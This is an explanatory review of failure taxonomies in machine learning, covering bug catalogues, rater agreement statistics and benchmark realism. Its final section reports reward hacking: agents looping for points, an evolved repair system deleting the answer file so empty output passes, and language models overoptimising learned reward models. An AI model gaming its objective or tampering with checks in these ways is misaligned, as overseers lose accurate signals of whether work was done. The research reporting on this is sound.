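# Failure taxonomies in machine learning and what they predict about more capable systems

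## What a failure taxonomy is and what it could predict

A failure taxonomy sorts the failures of a kind of system into named classes. Researchers have built them for machine learning since 2012, first for bugs in open-source software and later for breakdowns in large training runs and errors by language models. Their aims are usually modest. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) presents a taxonomy meant to help developers avoid common pitfalls, give testers a checklist, and guide the adding of artificial faults to see whether tests catch them. These uses all concern systems much like the ones the taxonomy was based on.

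People preparing for much stronger AI systems also want to use these catalogues to forecast failures, which is harder. If future failures resemble today's, engineers can develop remedies now, while mistakes do less harm, and reuse them later. Otherwise, the remedies may stop working just when failures do the most harm. In computer engineering, for example, running the same calculation on several identical machines protects against a broken chip, because chips mostly break independently, but it doesn't protect against a design flaw that all the machines share. Engineers who knew only about broken chips would have relied on this method too much.

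### The systems in question

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on many examples, scores the outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. The objective is what the score measures, such as the percentage of photographs the network labels correctly.

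A language model is a large neural network that developers first train to predict text. They then train most models further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the solution to a maths problem. An agent is a language model that takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

Machine learning systems can go wrong in ways that ordinary software cannot, because their behaviour comes partly from training. Humbatova and colleagues point out that a network may misbehave even if the code that builds it has no bugs, because someone chose a bad training setting or used unrepresentative data.

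### From fault to failure

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state (its computations, stored information and physical condition, among other things) that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error; investigators often have to infer the cause.

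One developer interviewed by Humbatova and colleagues had loaded data with its channels (in a photograph, the red, green and blue values) first instead of last. To his surprise, the program still ran. The mistake in the loading code was the fault, and it lay dormant until someone ran the program. Misplaced numbers then passed from layer to layer of the network, which was the error. Any bad prediction that resulted would be the failure. If a second program relies on that prediction, the first program's failure becomes a fault for the second, and the chain starts again. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* calls these steps activation (fault to error), propagation (error to failure) and causation (failure to new fault). A fault like this one, which gives wrong results without a crash or an error message, is called a silent bug.

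Many errors never become failures, because a later step overwrites the bad value or nothing uses it. This complicates forecasting, because a fault can sit in a weak system for years without appearing in any record of failures. It may become active only when a stronger successor built on the same code receives inputs that the old system never did.

A system can also fail while fully meeting its specification, if the specification misdescribed what people wanted. Avizienis and colleagues class this as a specification fault and note that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, by its consequences. In machine learning, the objective largely serves as the specification, so a badly chosen objective is a fault even if all the code is correct.

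A symptom is the failure an observer sees, and a root cause is the fault that started the chain of events leading to it. The two need not match one to one. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose call to an outside tool fails. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, the tool may have been offline, or the tool may have returned malformed output that the agent failed to check. A taxonomy of symptoms has one class for all three cases, while a taxonomy of causes has three classes, each with its own repair. Symptom classes will probably stay useful for longer, since any future system can produce a wrong output. Cause classes are more helpful for deciding what to fix, but a change of technology can make them obsolete.

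### How researchers build a taxonomy

One way to build a taxonomy is to start from principles. Avizienis and colleagues combined eight two-way distinctions, such as whether a fault arises inside or outside the system and whether somebody meant harm, and judged 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. Humbatova and colleagues instead started from reports, arguing that the classes are hard to list in advance while a field is still changing. Most taxonomies of machine learning failures follow some version of their procedure.

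They collected 1,059 items from GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss its faults, and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. At least two of the authors read each item and independently gave it a short label for its root cause. When they disagreed, a third reader joined in, and the whole group met to discuss 111 items. Only 149 of the items concerned a fault specific to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Over six rounds, the authors grouped similar labels into narrow classes and then into broader ones, stopping when a round produced no new broad class.

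Researchers call this point saturation, although there can still be classes left to find. The sixth round added no broad class, but its 48 relevant items still added 13 narrow ones. Saturation also applies only to the source being studied. When the group later interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, it found another 27 narrow classes and two broader ones. The interviewees mentioned a shortage of training data 14 times, but it never came up in the 1,059 written items, presumably because asking a question on a forum doesn't get anyone more data.

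The labels themselves need checking, since a class means little if two people who read the same report choose different ones. Simply counting how often they agree flatters them. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts the objection of the statistician Jacob Cohen that people who merely guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes that luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

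Suppose two people sort 100 reports into "data fault" and "code fault". They agree on 80, and each labels 70 reports "data fault". If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "data fault" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "code fault" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, well below the raw agreement of 0.80.

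If each person instead uses "data fault" 90 times and they still agree on 80 reports, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. The two people never agree on which reports are code faults, so their labels are worthless for the rare class, and a new kind of failure usually starts out rare. Because kappa also depends on how common each class is, values from different studies are not reliably comparable, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns doctors who read scans.

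Revising a taxonomy's definitions can raise agreement between the people who apply it. Li and colleagues got a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot. After they rewrote their definitions and boundary rules, a second person working independently reached a kappa between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the kind of label and the source of the reports.

### Four kinds of prediction

Avizienis and colleagues define fault forecasting as estimating how many faults are present, how many will occur, and what they are likely to cause. Engineers do this with statistical models that extrapolate from a system's past failures, and these models work best if the system stays roughly the same. AI systems change substantially from one generation to the next, so the claim that an old taxonomy "predicted" the new failures could mean any of four things.

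Saying that a taxonomy predicts later failures could mean that those failures fit its existing classes. The percentage that fit is the taxonomy's coverage. The cleanest way to measure coverage is a temporal hold-out, in which researchers freeze the taxonomy and apply it to failures reported afterwards. Li and colleagues did this with their catalogue of agent failures and placed 68 of 69 later records in its existing classes.

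Prediction could mean that the old catalogue showed how common each class of failure would be in later systems. A class's share is its percentage of all recorded failures, and shares vary even within one generation of systems because they depend on where researchers look. Breakdowns of outside tools made up 26.3% of the failures in the records that Li and colleagues took from GitHub, but only 2.8% in their records from the research literature.

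Severity, the harm a failure causes, is a separate matter. Humbatova and colleagues surveyed 21 developers, of whom 86% had met faults in the settings that control training and the same share had met faults in the preparation of training data. Among developers who had met each kind, 11% called the settings faults critical and 28% called the data faults critical. The numbers are small (two people against five), but they show that developers can meet two kinds of fault equally often and still rate one as critical more often. Severity also depends on where the system is used. A wrong answer that does no harm in a chat window may lose a lot of money in a program that makes payments.

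Finally, a taxonomy could help predict whether new classes of failure will appear. It cannot describe the classes it lacks, but the rate at which new classes turned up during its compilation hints at whether more exist. The figure of one new narrow class for every four reports suggests that many remained to be found. This is evidence mainly about more systems of the same kind, and it is of little use for predicting whether a different kind of system will fail in new ways.

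These predictions can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a company catalogues the failures of its first product, a program that answers customers' questions, and then applies the catalogue to a second product that can also act on customers' accounts.

| Class of failure | Share, first product | Average cost, first product | Share, second product | Average cost, second product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
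| Bad input data | 60% | $100 | 15% | $100 |
| Wrong settings | 30% | $200 | 20% | $300 |
| Wrong action | 10% | $500 | 63% | $10,000 |
| Fits no class | 0% | – | 2% | $50,000 |

The catalogue covers 98% of the failures, so a paper that reported only coverage would call it a success even though the company's forecasts were far off. The company expected wrong actions to make up a tenth of its failures, and they made up nearly two thirds. It expected the average failure to cost $170, and the average was $7,375, about 43 times as much. Coverage also counts every failure once, however bad it is, so it doesn't reflect that the 2% of failures that fit no class account for about 14% of the total cost.

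Shares can also mislead when the total number of failures changes. If the second product fails only a fifth as often as the first, it has 20 failures for every 100 of the old product's. Wrong actions have then risen only from 10 to about 13, even though their share of failures has grown sixfold. Anyone comparing shares across generations also needs to know the totals.

Coverage is also easy to raise by making the categories broader. Merging the first three rows of the table into "something was wrong with the product" would bring coverage to 100%, but an engineer would learn nothing from the category. The two-way distinctions of Avizienis and colleagues have full coverage by design, since every fault, including those of machines that nobody has built, arises either inside a system or outside it. Catch-all classes also raise coverage. Li and colleagues allow a "general" label for records with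 too little detail to support a finer one, which is honest but also makes records easier to place.

Coverage can fall steeply when the classes are narrower, even among catalogues from the same period. Li and colleagues compared their scheme with MAST, a list of 14 ways in which groups of cooperating language models fail, and found that 63% of their GitHub records belonged to types that MAST lacks. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how many classes there are and how broad they are. A more demanding test would be to check whether a repair devised for the old failures in a class also works on the new ones, which requires an experiment and can't be done by relabelling old reports.

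### Three senses of "more capable"

"More capable" is as vague as "predict". A system can become more capable because its developers use more hardware, because the model is better, or because people let it work for longer on its own, and each affects its failures differently.

Adding hardware mainly increases the number of parts that can break. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Suppose each chip breaks once every five years on average. A team with ten chips would have a breakdown about twice a year, while a team with 100,000 would have about 55 a day. The large team faces the same class of failure as the small one, but has to organise its work around breakdowns that the small team could ignore.

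A better model answers more of the same questions correctly, but its users may not see fewer failures, because they tend to give it harder work. Models also improve in different ways. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, with more data and computation in the first stage of training. Since January 2025, according to the same report, gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation while a model works on its answer. Evidence about how a weakness changes as models get larger may therefore not apply to models that improved in other ways.

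Small error rates add up when an agent works independently for longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step task without an error about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. If a better model cuts the error rate to one step in a thousand and users respond by giving it 1,000-step tasks, the figure is again about 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. It underestimates success when the agent checks its own work or when the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer tasks. Even so, a large improvement in the model can leave the rate of failed tasks unchanged. Each failure may also do more harm, because people have fewer chances to intervene before the harm occurs when an agent works alone for longer.

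## Bugs in machine learning programs, 2012 to 2020

Engineers had been classifying faults in ordinary software for decades before anyone did the same for machine learning. Their experience gives a rough idea of how well one program's faults predict another's. The same kinds of fault mostly recurred from program to program, though statistics from one program mostly did not hold for another.

### What ordinary software had shown

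*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a scheme developed at IBM. After repairing a fault, a programmer assigns it one of eight types according to what the repair involved. An assignment fault can be fixed by changing a few lines, such as correcting a starting value, while a function fault affects a major capability and needs a formal design change. The other types are interface, checking, algorithm, timing, documentation and build (mistakes in managing versions and assembling the product). The labels are more likely to be accurate because the programmer describes work just completed and doesn't have to guess which stage of development went wrong.

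IBM expected the share of each of these fault types to change as a product moved through development, and used the changes to diagnose problems. Function faults should appear early, during design, and be rare by the final tests. In one component with a troubled history, they instead rose to almost half of all faults in the last period, which suggested that another design review was needed more than further testing of the code.

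The list of fault types also grew, from five in a first pilot to eight when IBM moved from a proof of concept to production software. The pilot software did one thing at a time, so a catalogue of its faults could not have included timing faults, which arise when several processes share a resource. But an engineer who knew that the production version would run several processes at once could have guessed that timing faults would appear.

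Statistical models trained on one software project rarely predicted defects well in another. *Cross-project defect prediction*, a 2009 study by Zimmermann and four colleagues, used measurements such as how much the code had changed, how complex it was and how many bugs had turned up before release to predict which parts of a program contained defects. The group trained a model on one system and tested it on another, in 622 combinations drawn from 12 systems. They counted a prediction as successful if accuracy (the percentage of parts classified correctly), precision (the percentage of flagged parts that were defective) and recall (the percentage of defective parts that the model flagged) all exceeded 75%. Only 21 of the 622 predictions (3.4%) succeeded.

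That threshold was high even for predictions within a single project. Zimmermann also lists six models that others had tested that way, and only two exceed 75% on both precision and recall, so some of the models behind the 601 unsuccessful predictions might have fallen short even on the project that supplied their training data. Other predictions missed the threshold by much more. A model trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, but a model trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of those in Firefox. Both programs are browsers with a few million lines of code, so an obvious similarity between projects did not guarantee that a model would transfer, and transfer in one direction did not imply transfer in the other.

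These models predicted the location of defects, not their type, so the result bears only indirectly on taxonomies. It is mainly a reason not to assume that rates and shares found in one system will hold in the next.

### The first machine learning catalogues

The earliest studies of machine learning bugs, which Humbatova and colleagues review, stayed close to this tradition. In 2012 Thung and colleagues labelled 500 bug reports and fixes from three open-source projects (Apache Mahout, Lucene and OpenNLP), using existing categories of software defects. In 2017 Sun and colleagues sorted 329 resolved reports from scikit-learn, Caffe and Paddle into seven categories. Both groups studied faults inside libraries that other developers build on, so they learned little about the mistakes people make when they use such a library to train their own models.

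In 2018, Zhang and colleagues collected 175 bugs from programs that use TensorFlow, Google's library for deep learning, and sorted them into seven kinds of root cause and four kinds of symptom. The causes included unsuitable settings or network structures, arrays of numbers with mismatched shapes, misuse of TensorFlow's functions, and changes to those functions between versions.

Another of the seven classes was confusion about how TensorFlow runs calculations. At the time, programmers had to describe the whole calculation before running it, and newcomers mixed up the two stages. TensorFlow 2.0, released in 2019, runs each step immediately by default, so most of the reason for these bugs disappeared about a year after Zhang and colleagues described them.

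*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) covered five libraries: Caffe, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch. It identified 415 bugs in 2,716 well-rated Stack Overflow posts and 555 in 500 GitHub fixes. Agreement between the two labellers, measured by kappa, was close to zero on the first 5% of the posts, rose to 0.82 after a training session and later passed 0.90. About 26% of the bugs in the posts were data bugs, meaning badly formatted or uncleaned input. About two thirds of all bugs crashed the program.

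The group also found that between 2015 and 2018 data bugs fell from 30% to 10% of the TensorFlow bugs and from 27% to 15% of the Keras bugs, but stayed close to half of the Torch bugs. Islam and colleagues suggest that better tools may explain the decline, such as pandas, a library for inspecting and cleaning tables of data. Meanwhile, faults in the logic of the network's structure rose from 30% to 100% of the Caffe bugs. The Caffe rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group had only 35 Caffe posts about bugs in total and a single year's share may rest on a handful of them. Even so, a forecast for 2018 based on the 2015 shares would have overestimated TensorFlow's share of data bugs threefold.

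### Ninety-two types of fault

Humbatova and colleagues sorted 375 faults, 149 from written sources and 226 from interviews, into 92 narrow types under five top-level classes.

The model class concerns the design of the network. One interviewee's team had assumed that each half of its network needed at least four layers, then got better results with about half as many. The class for tensors and inputs covers data of the wrong shape, type or format. (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.) One developer, for example, had used a tensor with its dimensions swapped.

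Training is the largest class. It covers faults in the training data and its preparation, the settings that control training, and the loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. One of these settings is the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. An interviewee recalled that changing it by a factor of 10 or 100 could shift accuracy by 10% to 15%. The GPU class covers faults in using the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic, including code that refers to the wrong processor. The API class covers misuse of a library's functions, such as a missing or misplaced call.

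Humbatova and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with the one Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. By their count, the seven classes in the earlier taxonomy covered at most 13 of their 92 types, or 14%, which left 79 new ones. The low coverage mostly reflects how finely each group divided its classes, since deep learning had changed very little between the two studies. One of the 2018 classes was broad enough to include both missing layers and bad learning rates. Humbatova and colleagues matched it to just two of their own narrow types, but a more generous reader could have matched it to a dozen.

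The 21 developers in the later survey judged 15 groups of faults, 13 of which had each been encountered by at least half of the developers. Problems with training data were the most common, encountered by 95%, and a missing, redundant or wrong layer was the least common, at 24%. Participants also named seven faults they thought the taxonomy lacked. The researchers judged that three were ordinary coding errors, one was an effect and not a cause, and the other three fitted existing types. This is encouraging but weak evidence of the taxonomy's coverage, because the participants worked in the same period as the people whose faults went into it.

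### How the source decides the result

The interviews added 27 of the 92 types and produced a very different ranking. The table shows every type that was among the five most frequent in either source.

| Type of fault | Written reports (149 faults) | Interviews (226 faults) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong shape of input to a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Missing data preparation | 11 | 22 |
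| Wrong use of the API | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong shape of input to a method | 6 | 0 |
| Poorly chosen network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong data preparation | 2 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels in training data | 1 | 12 |

Missing data preparation is the only fault type in both top fives. Mismatched tensor shapes usually stop the program with an error message, which a developer can paste into a question for a stranger to answer, but a stranger can't fix bad labels or a shortage of data. The written record is therefore full of faults that are easy to fix. Among surveyed developers who had met problems with training data, 78% said that finding and fixing them took a lot of effort, while nobody said so of wrong tensor shapes. Some of the interviewees had answered many questions on Stack Overflow, and one of them called the site and real projects "two worlds, completely different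 worlds".

Interviews have their own biases. The interviewers opened with a general question but then asked about particular topics, including training data, network structure, the loss function and hardware. This may partly explain why data problems came up so often and the API never did.

Filtering before labelling also affected which bugs the taxonomies include. When Humbatova and colleagues inspected 100 randomly chosen fixes and discussions from GitHub, 97 concerned ordinary programming rather than the use of a deep learning library. The group therefore kept only items that contained at least one of 105 words connected with deep learning, such as "layer" or "tensor". The filter was sensible for the study's purpose, but the typical bug in a deep learning project is probably an ordinary one that no deep learning taxonomy includes.

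Islam and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that bugs follow a similar pattern on Stack Overflow and GitHub, because statistical tests found a significant difference for only one of 11 bug types and one of ten root causes. But each test compared only five percentages from each source, one per library, so it could easily miss a large difference, and the results are not evidence that the two sources agree. The percentages are often far apart. Data bugs were 30% of the TensorFlow bugs on Stack Overflow and 0% on GitHub. Changes to a library's functions caused 9% of the TensorFlow bugs in one source and 58% in the other.

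*A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems* (Pepe, Zampetti and colleagues, 2024) examines 443 comments in which programmers flagged shortcomings in their own code with words such as "TODO" or "FIXME". Most of its 41 types describe solutions that work but could be better, not breakdowns. One type, suboptimal prompting, would have been very unlikely to appear in a catalogue from 2019.

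### Silent bugs

Silent bugs are especially likely to go unrecorded. The developer who loaded his data with its channels in the wrong order had a silent bug. A simplified case shows how a program with such a bug can still run.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Some files list the red, green and blue values of the first pixel, then those of the second, and so on. Others list all 1,024 red values, then all the green ones, then all the blue ones. Suppose a program expects the pixel-by-pixel order and receives the colour-by-colour order. The count is correct, so no check fails. But the program reads the red values of three neighbouring pixels as the colour of the first pixel, and roughly the top third of the resulting picture is made of red values alone. Every photograph is scrambled in the same way, so the network can still learn something from them, and its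 accuracy may look like that of a mediocre model.

In ordinary software, a wrong answer normally proves there is a fault. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) points out that this doesn't hold for neural networks, because even one built without mistakes will misclassify some inputs. The paper gives the example of a Stack Overflow user whose network ran normally but did not learn. The code was all legal, but the user had chosen the wrong loss function for classification and left out the activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers without which a stack of layers can do no more than a single layer.

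A silent bug in a library affects every program built on it, and users tend to suspect their own code first. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a library that runs on top of TensorFlow, and found 77 silent bugs that users could reproduce and developers had fixed. In one case, a network classified its four training examples perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, after the user saved and reloaded it.

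Another bug distorted the reported loss whenever the last batch of data was smaller than the others. If a batch of two examples has an average loss of 10 and a batch of one has a loss of 9, the average over all three examples is (2 × 10 + 9) / 3 ≈ 9.67. Keras gave both batches equal weight and reported (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5. The bug did not affect training, but someone comparing two models by their reported losses could have chosen the wrong one.

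Wrong calculations were the most common of the seven kinds of effect, at 30%, and misleading displays, most of them harmless, made up another 20%. The 77 cases include only bugs that somebody noticed. Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers, 73% of whom considered silent bugs more troublesome than bugs that cause an error or make a program hang.

Researchers disagree about how common silent bugs are in users' own programs. Manke, Wardat and colleagues (2024) write in *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* that earlier studies found more than 60% of bugs to be silent, citing Islam and colleagues and Humbatova and colleagues. That figure is hard to reconcile with either source. Islam and colleagues report that about 66% of bugs cause a crash, and Humbatova and colleagues sort faults by cause and do not count symptoms.

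Manke and colleagues observe that GPU, API and tensor faults tend to crash a program, while model and training faults usually show up as poor accuracy. Tensor and API faults are prominent in developers' written reports, but model and training faults dominate the interviews with developers. Silent bugs, which don't crash the program, are therefore probably a minority of the bugs developers post about and a majority of those they remember.

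### How real the collected faults are

Researchers also turned many of these reports into benchmarks, collections of faulty programs and their repairs for testing debugging tools. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues examined 490 faults from five benchmarks in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2026, first released in December 2024). They first discarded 185 for reasons such as dead links, duplicates, questions that described no fault, and "faulty" programs that were identical to the repaired ones.

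They checked the other 305 faults against four conditions. The faulty code and the repair each had to match the original report. The training data had to be the data the report mentioned, and it had to be realistic, which ruled out random numbers. Only 47 faults, or 15.4%, met all four conditions. Code and repair both matched in 41.6% of cases, and the data was realistic in 42.6%.

Some programs in the benchmark differ drastically from the originals. One Stack Overflow user had a network that predicted zero whenever the correct answer was negative, and posted a list of correct answers to illustrate the problem. The benchmark's version of the program trains the network on that list, cut into eight columns, instead of on the user's data file.

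Most of the trouble comes from relying on Stack Overflow, which supplied about 84% of the faults. Posts there often lack the full code or the data, so the makers had to fill the gaps themselves. GitHub could not easily replace it, because developers often upload a model only once it works, leaving no record of the faults they fixed along the way.

Jahangirova and colleagues also tried to reproduce 90 of the faults. They dropped the two conditions about data for faults in tensor shapes, because the data hardly matters there. They ran each faulty program and its repair 20 times. They could reproduce only 49 faults, 46 of which behaved consistently. Of the 41 they could not reproduce, 19 depended on versions of Python or of libraries that they could no longer use.

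This affects the taxonomies less than the benchmarks, since a person can often classify a fault from a description without running the program. But the study does show a weakness in giving each report one label. The 305 faulty programs contained 547 faults, an average of 1.8 each, and a developer who repairs only one fault in a program may see no improvement.

Evidence about remedies is the most affected. A tool built by Wardat and colleagues detected 34 of the 40 faulty networks in their own benchmark. Jahangirova and colleagues could assess 38 faults from that benchmark, and only 11 met all four conditions. The programs were also simple. Among 90 faults that involved a well-known public dataset, 52 involved MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. There is therefore little evidence here about whether debugging methods devised for old faults also work on new ones.

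### What a reader in 2020 could have predicted

A reader in 2020 could have confidently predicted that the broad classes would last, because every neural network needs data, a design, a training procedure, software and hardware, and the five top classes roughly match that list. But the prediction was safe only because it was so general, and it gave little guidance about what to prepare for.

Some narrower forecasts were also reasonable. New versions of libraries would keep breaking old programs. Tools would catch more of the faults that a computer can check for, such as badly formatted input, so a larger proportion of the remaining faults would be silent. Islam and colleagues had counted input in the wrong form, so the decline in data bugs did not show that data problems in general were going away. The interviewees complained of too little data and wrong labels, which no format check will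 detect.

The percentages of bugs by category were hardly worth forecasting, because they had changed threefold in three years within one library and differed by even more between two sources in the same study. Percentages in later catalogues of agent failures would also depend on the source.

There was also good reason to expect new classes of fault, because the last round of labelling and the interviews were both still adding narrow types. IBM's experience with timing faults suggested that the plans for the next system could help predict these classes. For instance, if developers planned to train on more processors, more faults in coordinating them could be expected. The GPU class already included a few failures of parallel computation.

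The reports all came from people building or repairing a program. Nobody had asked the people who used the finished system or were affected by its decisions, so the catalogues offered little help with failures that only those people would notice.

A badly chosen objective is the hardest case to judge. The taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues includes loss functions that fail to represent what the developer wants, and 65% of the surveyed developers had met faults connected with the loss function. One interviewee had to replace a loss function that rewarded a network for learning to "predict one class very well" while it failed on the others. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not want, would fit this category, so a test of coverage would count it as predicted. But the interviewee's problem was visible in the network's poor results on the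 neglected classes. Nothing in the taxonomy would have led a reader to expect systems that found loopholes their designers had never thought of, although researchers who trained programs to play games already had a collection of examples.

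## Wrong objectives, from game-playing agents to language models

Developers train a system to do well on a measure, and the measure is rarely exactly what they want. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, arises from this mismatch. It is older than deep learning and has recurred in each later generation of trained systems, so researchers can compare early examples with later failures.

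### Loopholes in games and simulations

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. The best-known case of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

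An agent can learn this behavior without understanding the game or intending to cheat. Early in training, it steers almost at random and hits some targets by luck. The training algorithm makes the actions that led to those points more likely, the agent tries variations on them, and the variations that earn points faster replace the rest. Turning back to a target that is about to reappear can earn points sooner than racing on to the next one. The score does not penalize a boat for never finishing, so training does not steer the agent away from circling. A more thorough search is more likely to find such a circle if one exists.

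Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal because it learns slowly from a single reward at the end. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that the designer gives every position a value and rewards the agent for the change in value at each move. Under this scheme, a boat that earns ten points by moving towards the finish loses them when it moves back, so a full circle earns nothing, ignoring any discount for delay.

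Ng, Harada and Russell had proved in 1999 that rewards of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged. Randløv and Alstrøm had given them an example of the problem a year earlier, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal without penalising it for moving away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. The boat repeated this failure 17 years after the explanation and remedy were published. OpenAI's team had used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that it reflected the goal of finishing the race.

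In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected similar cases from people who breed programs by repeated selection, a different training method with the same weakness. One system was meant to repair faulty software, and each repair was graded by comparing the program's output with a file of correct answers. The system deleted the file and printed nothing, which counted as a match. When it had to fix a program that sorts lists, its version always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because it had no numbers out of order.

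Some agents pursue the wrong goal even though their reward is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a review of failures in recent models, describes a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always on the right during training, so the agent learned to move right and missed the coin when testers put it on the left. The problem was in the training examples, so the fix is to vary the coin's position during training rather than rewrite the reward.

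### More capable agents and lower true scores

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, one of the first systematic studies of reward hacking. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, the blood sugar of a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment they wrote a true reward, which stood for what people wanted, and one or more flawed proxies for it. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a related but different quantity, and some covered only part of the area or time that mattered. The researchers trained agents on a proxy and scored them on both rewards. They varied the agents' capability by changing the network size, the length of training, the precision of the actions, and the accuracy of the observations.

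In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy road. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. An invented example with ten cars shows how the average speed can rise without journeys getting shorter. If the agent's car joins the road, all ten cars travel at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine continue at 30 and the average is 27. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the stopped car never arrives.

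Cars controlled by smaller networks joined the road, while those controlled by larger networks stopped. The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues called such a change a phase transition. Extrapolating from the results of the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

In five of the nine pairings of an environment with a flawed proxy, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four the drop was sudden. The researchers chose the flaws themselves, so these fractions do not measure how often real objectives fail in this way. The experiments do show that good behaviour by a weak agent is poor evidence that its objective is sound, because the small networks had the same faulty reward as the large ones but their behaviour did not reveal the fault.

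### Optimising a learned reward too far

OpenAI's 2016 post suggested replacing hand-written rewards with human judgement, and a version of this became a standard part of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. But the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and the same post warned that a reward based on a neural network might contain "unnatural" regions, where the reward is high but matches no sensible goal.

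Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgements, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller reward models. During optimisation, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

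One method they tested was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model rates highest. The gold score then followed a simple curve:

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is about ln n − 1 when n is large. The constant α reflects how much selection improves true quality at the start, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors offset that gain as d grows. The researchers fitted both constants to the data.

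With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = α / (2β) = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. That corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, the reward falls to 0.75. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, it is zero, and the selection does no better than taking the first answer the model writes. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a slightly different form, d × (α − β × ln d), which also rises and then falls.

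Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. Larger language models gained less from it, but they did not over-optimise more. This differs from Pan's result, in which larger networks did more harm to the true goal. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but together the results suggest that greater capability does not always make reward hacking worse, and that a more capable reward model can reduce it. Gao's gold score was the output of a model, so his curve could not show any mistakes that the gold model shared with the smaller reward models.

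### Two coding errors

An objective can also be wrong because of a coding error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from training OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages of text in ways that people rated highly. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the worst-rated text earned the highest reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a second term, meant to keep the text close to ordinary language, and the output remained fluent. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when training had finished.

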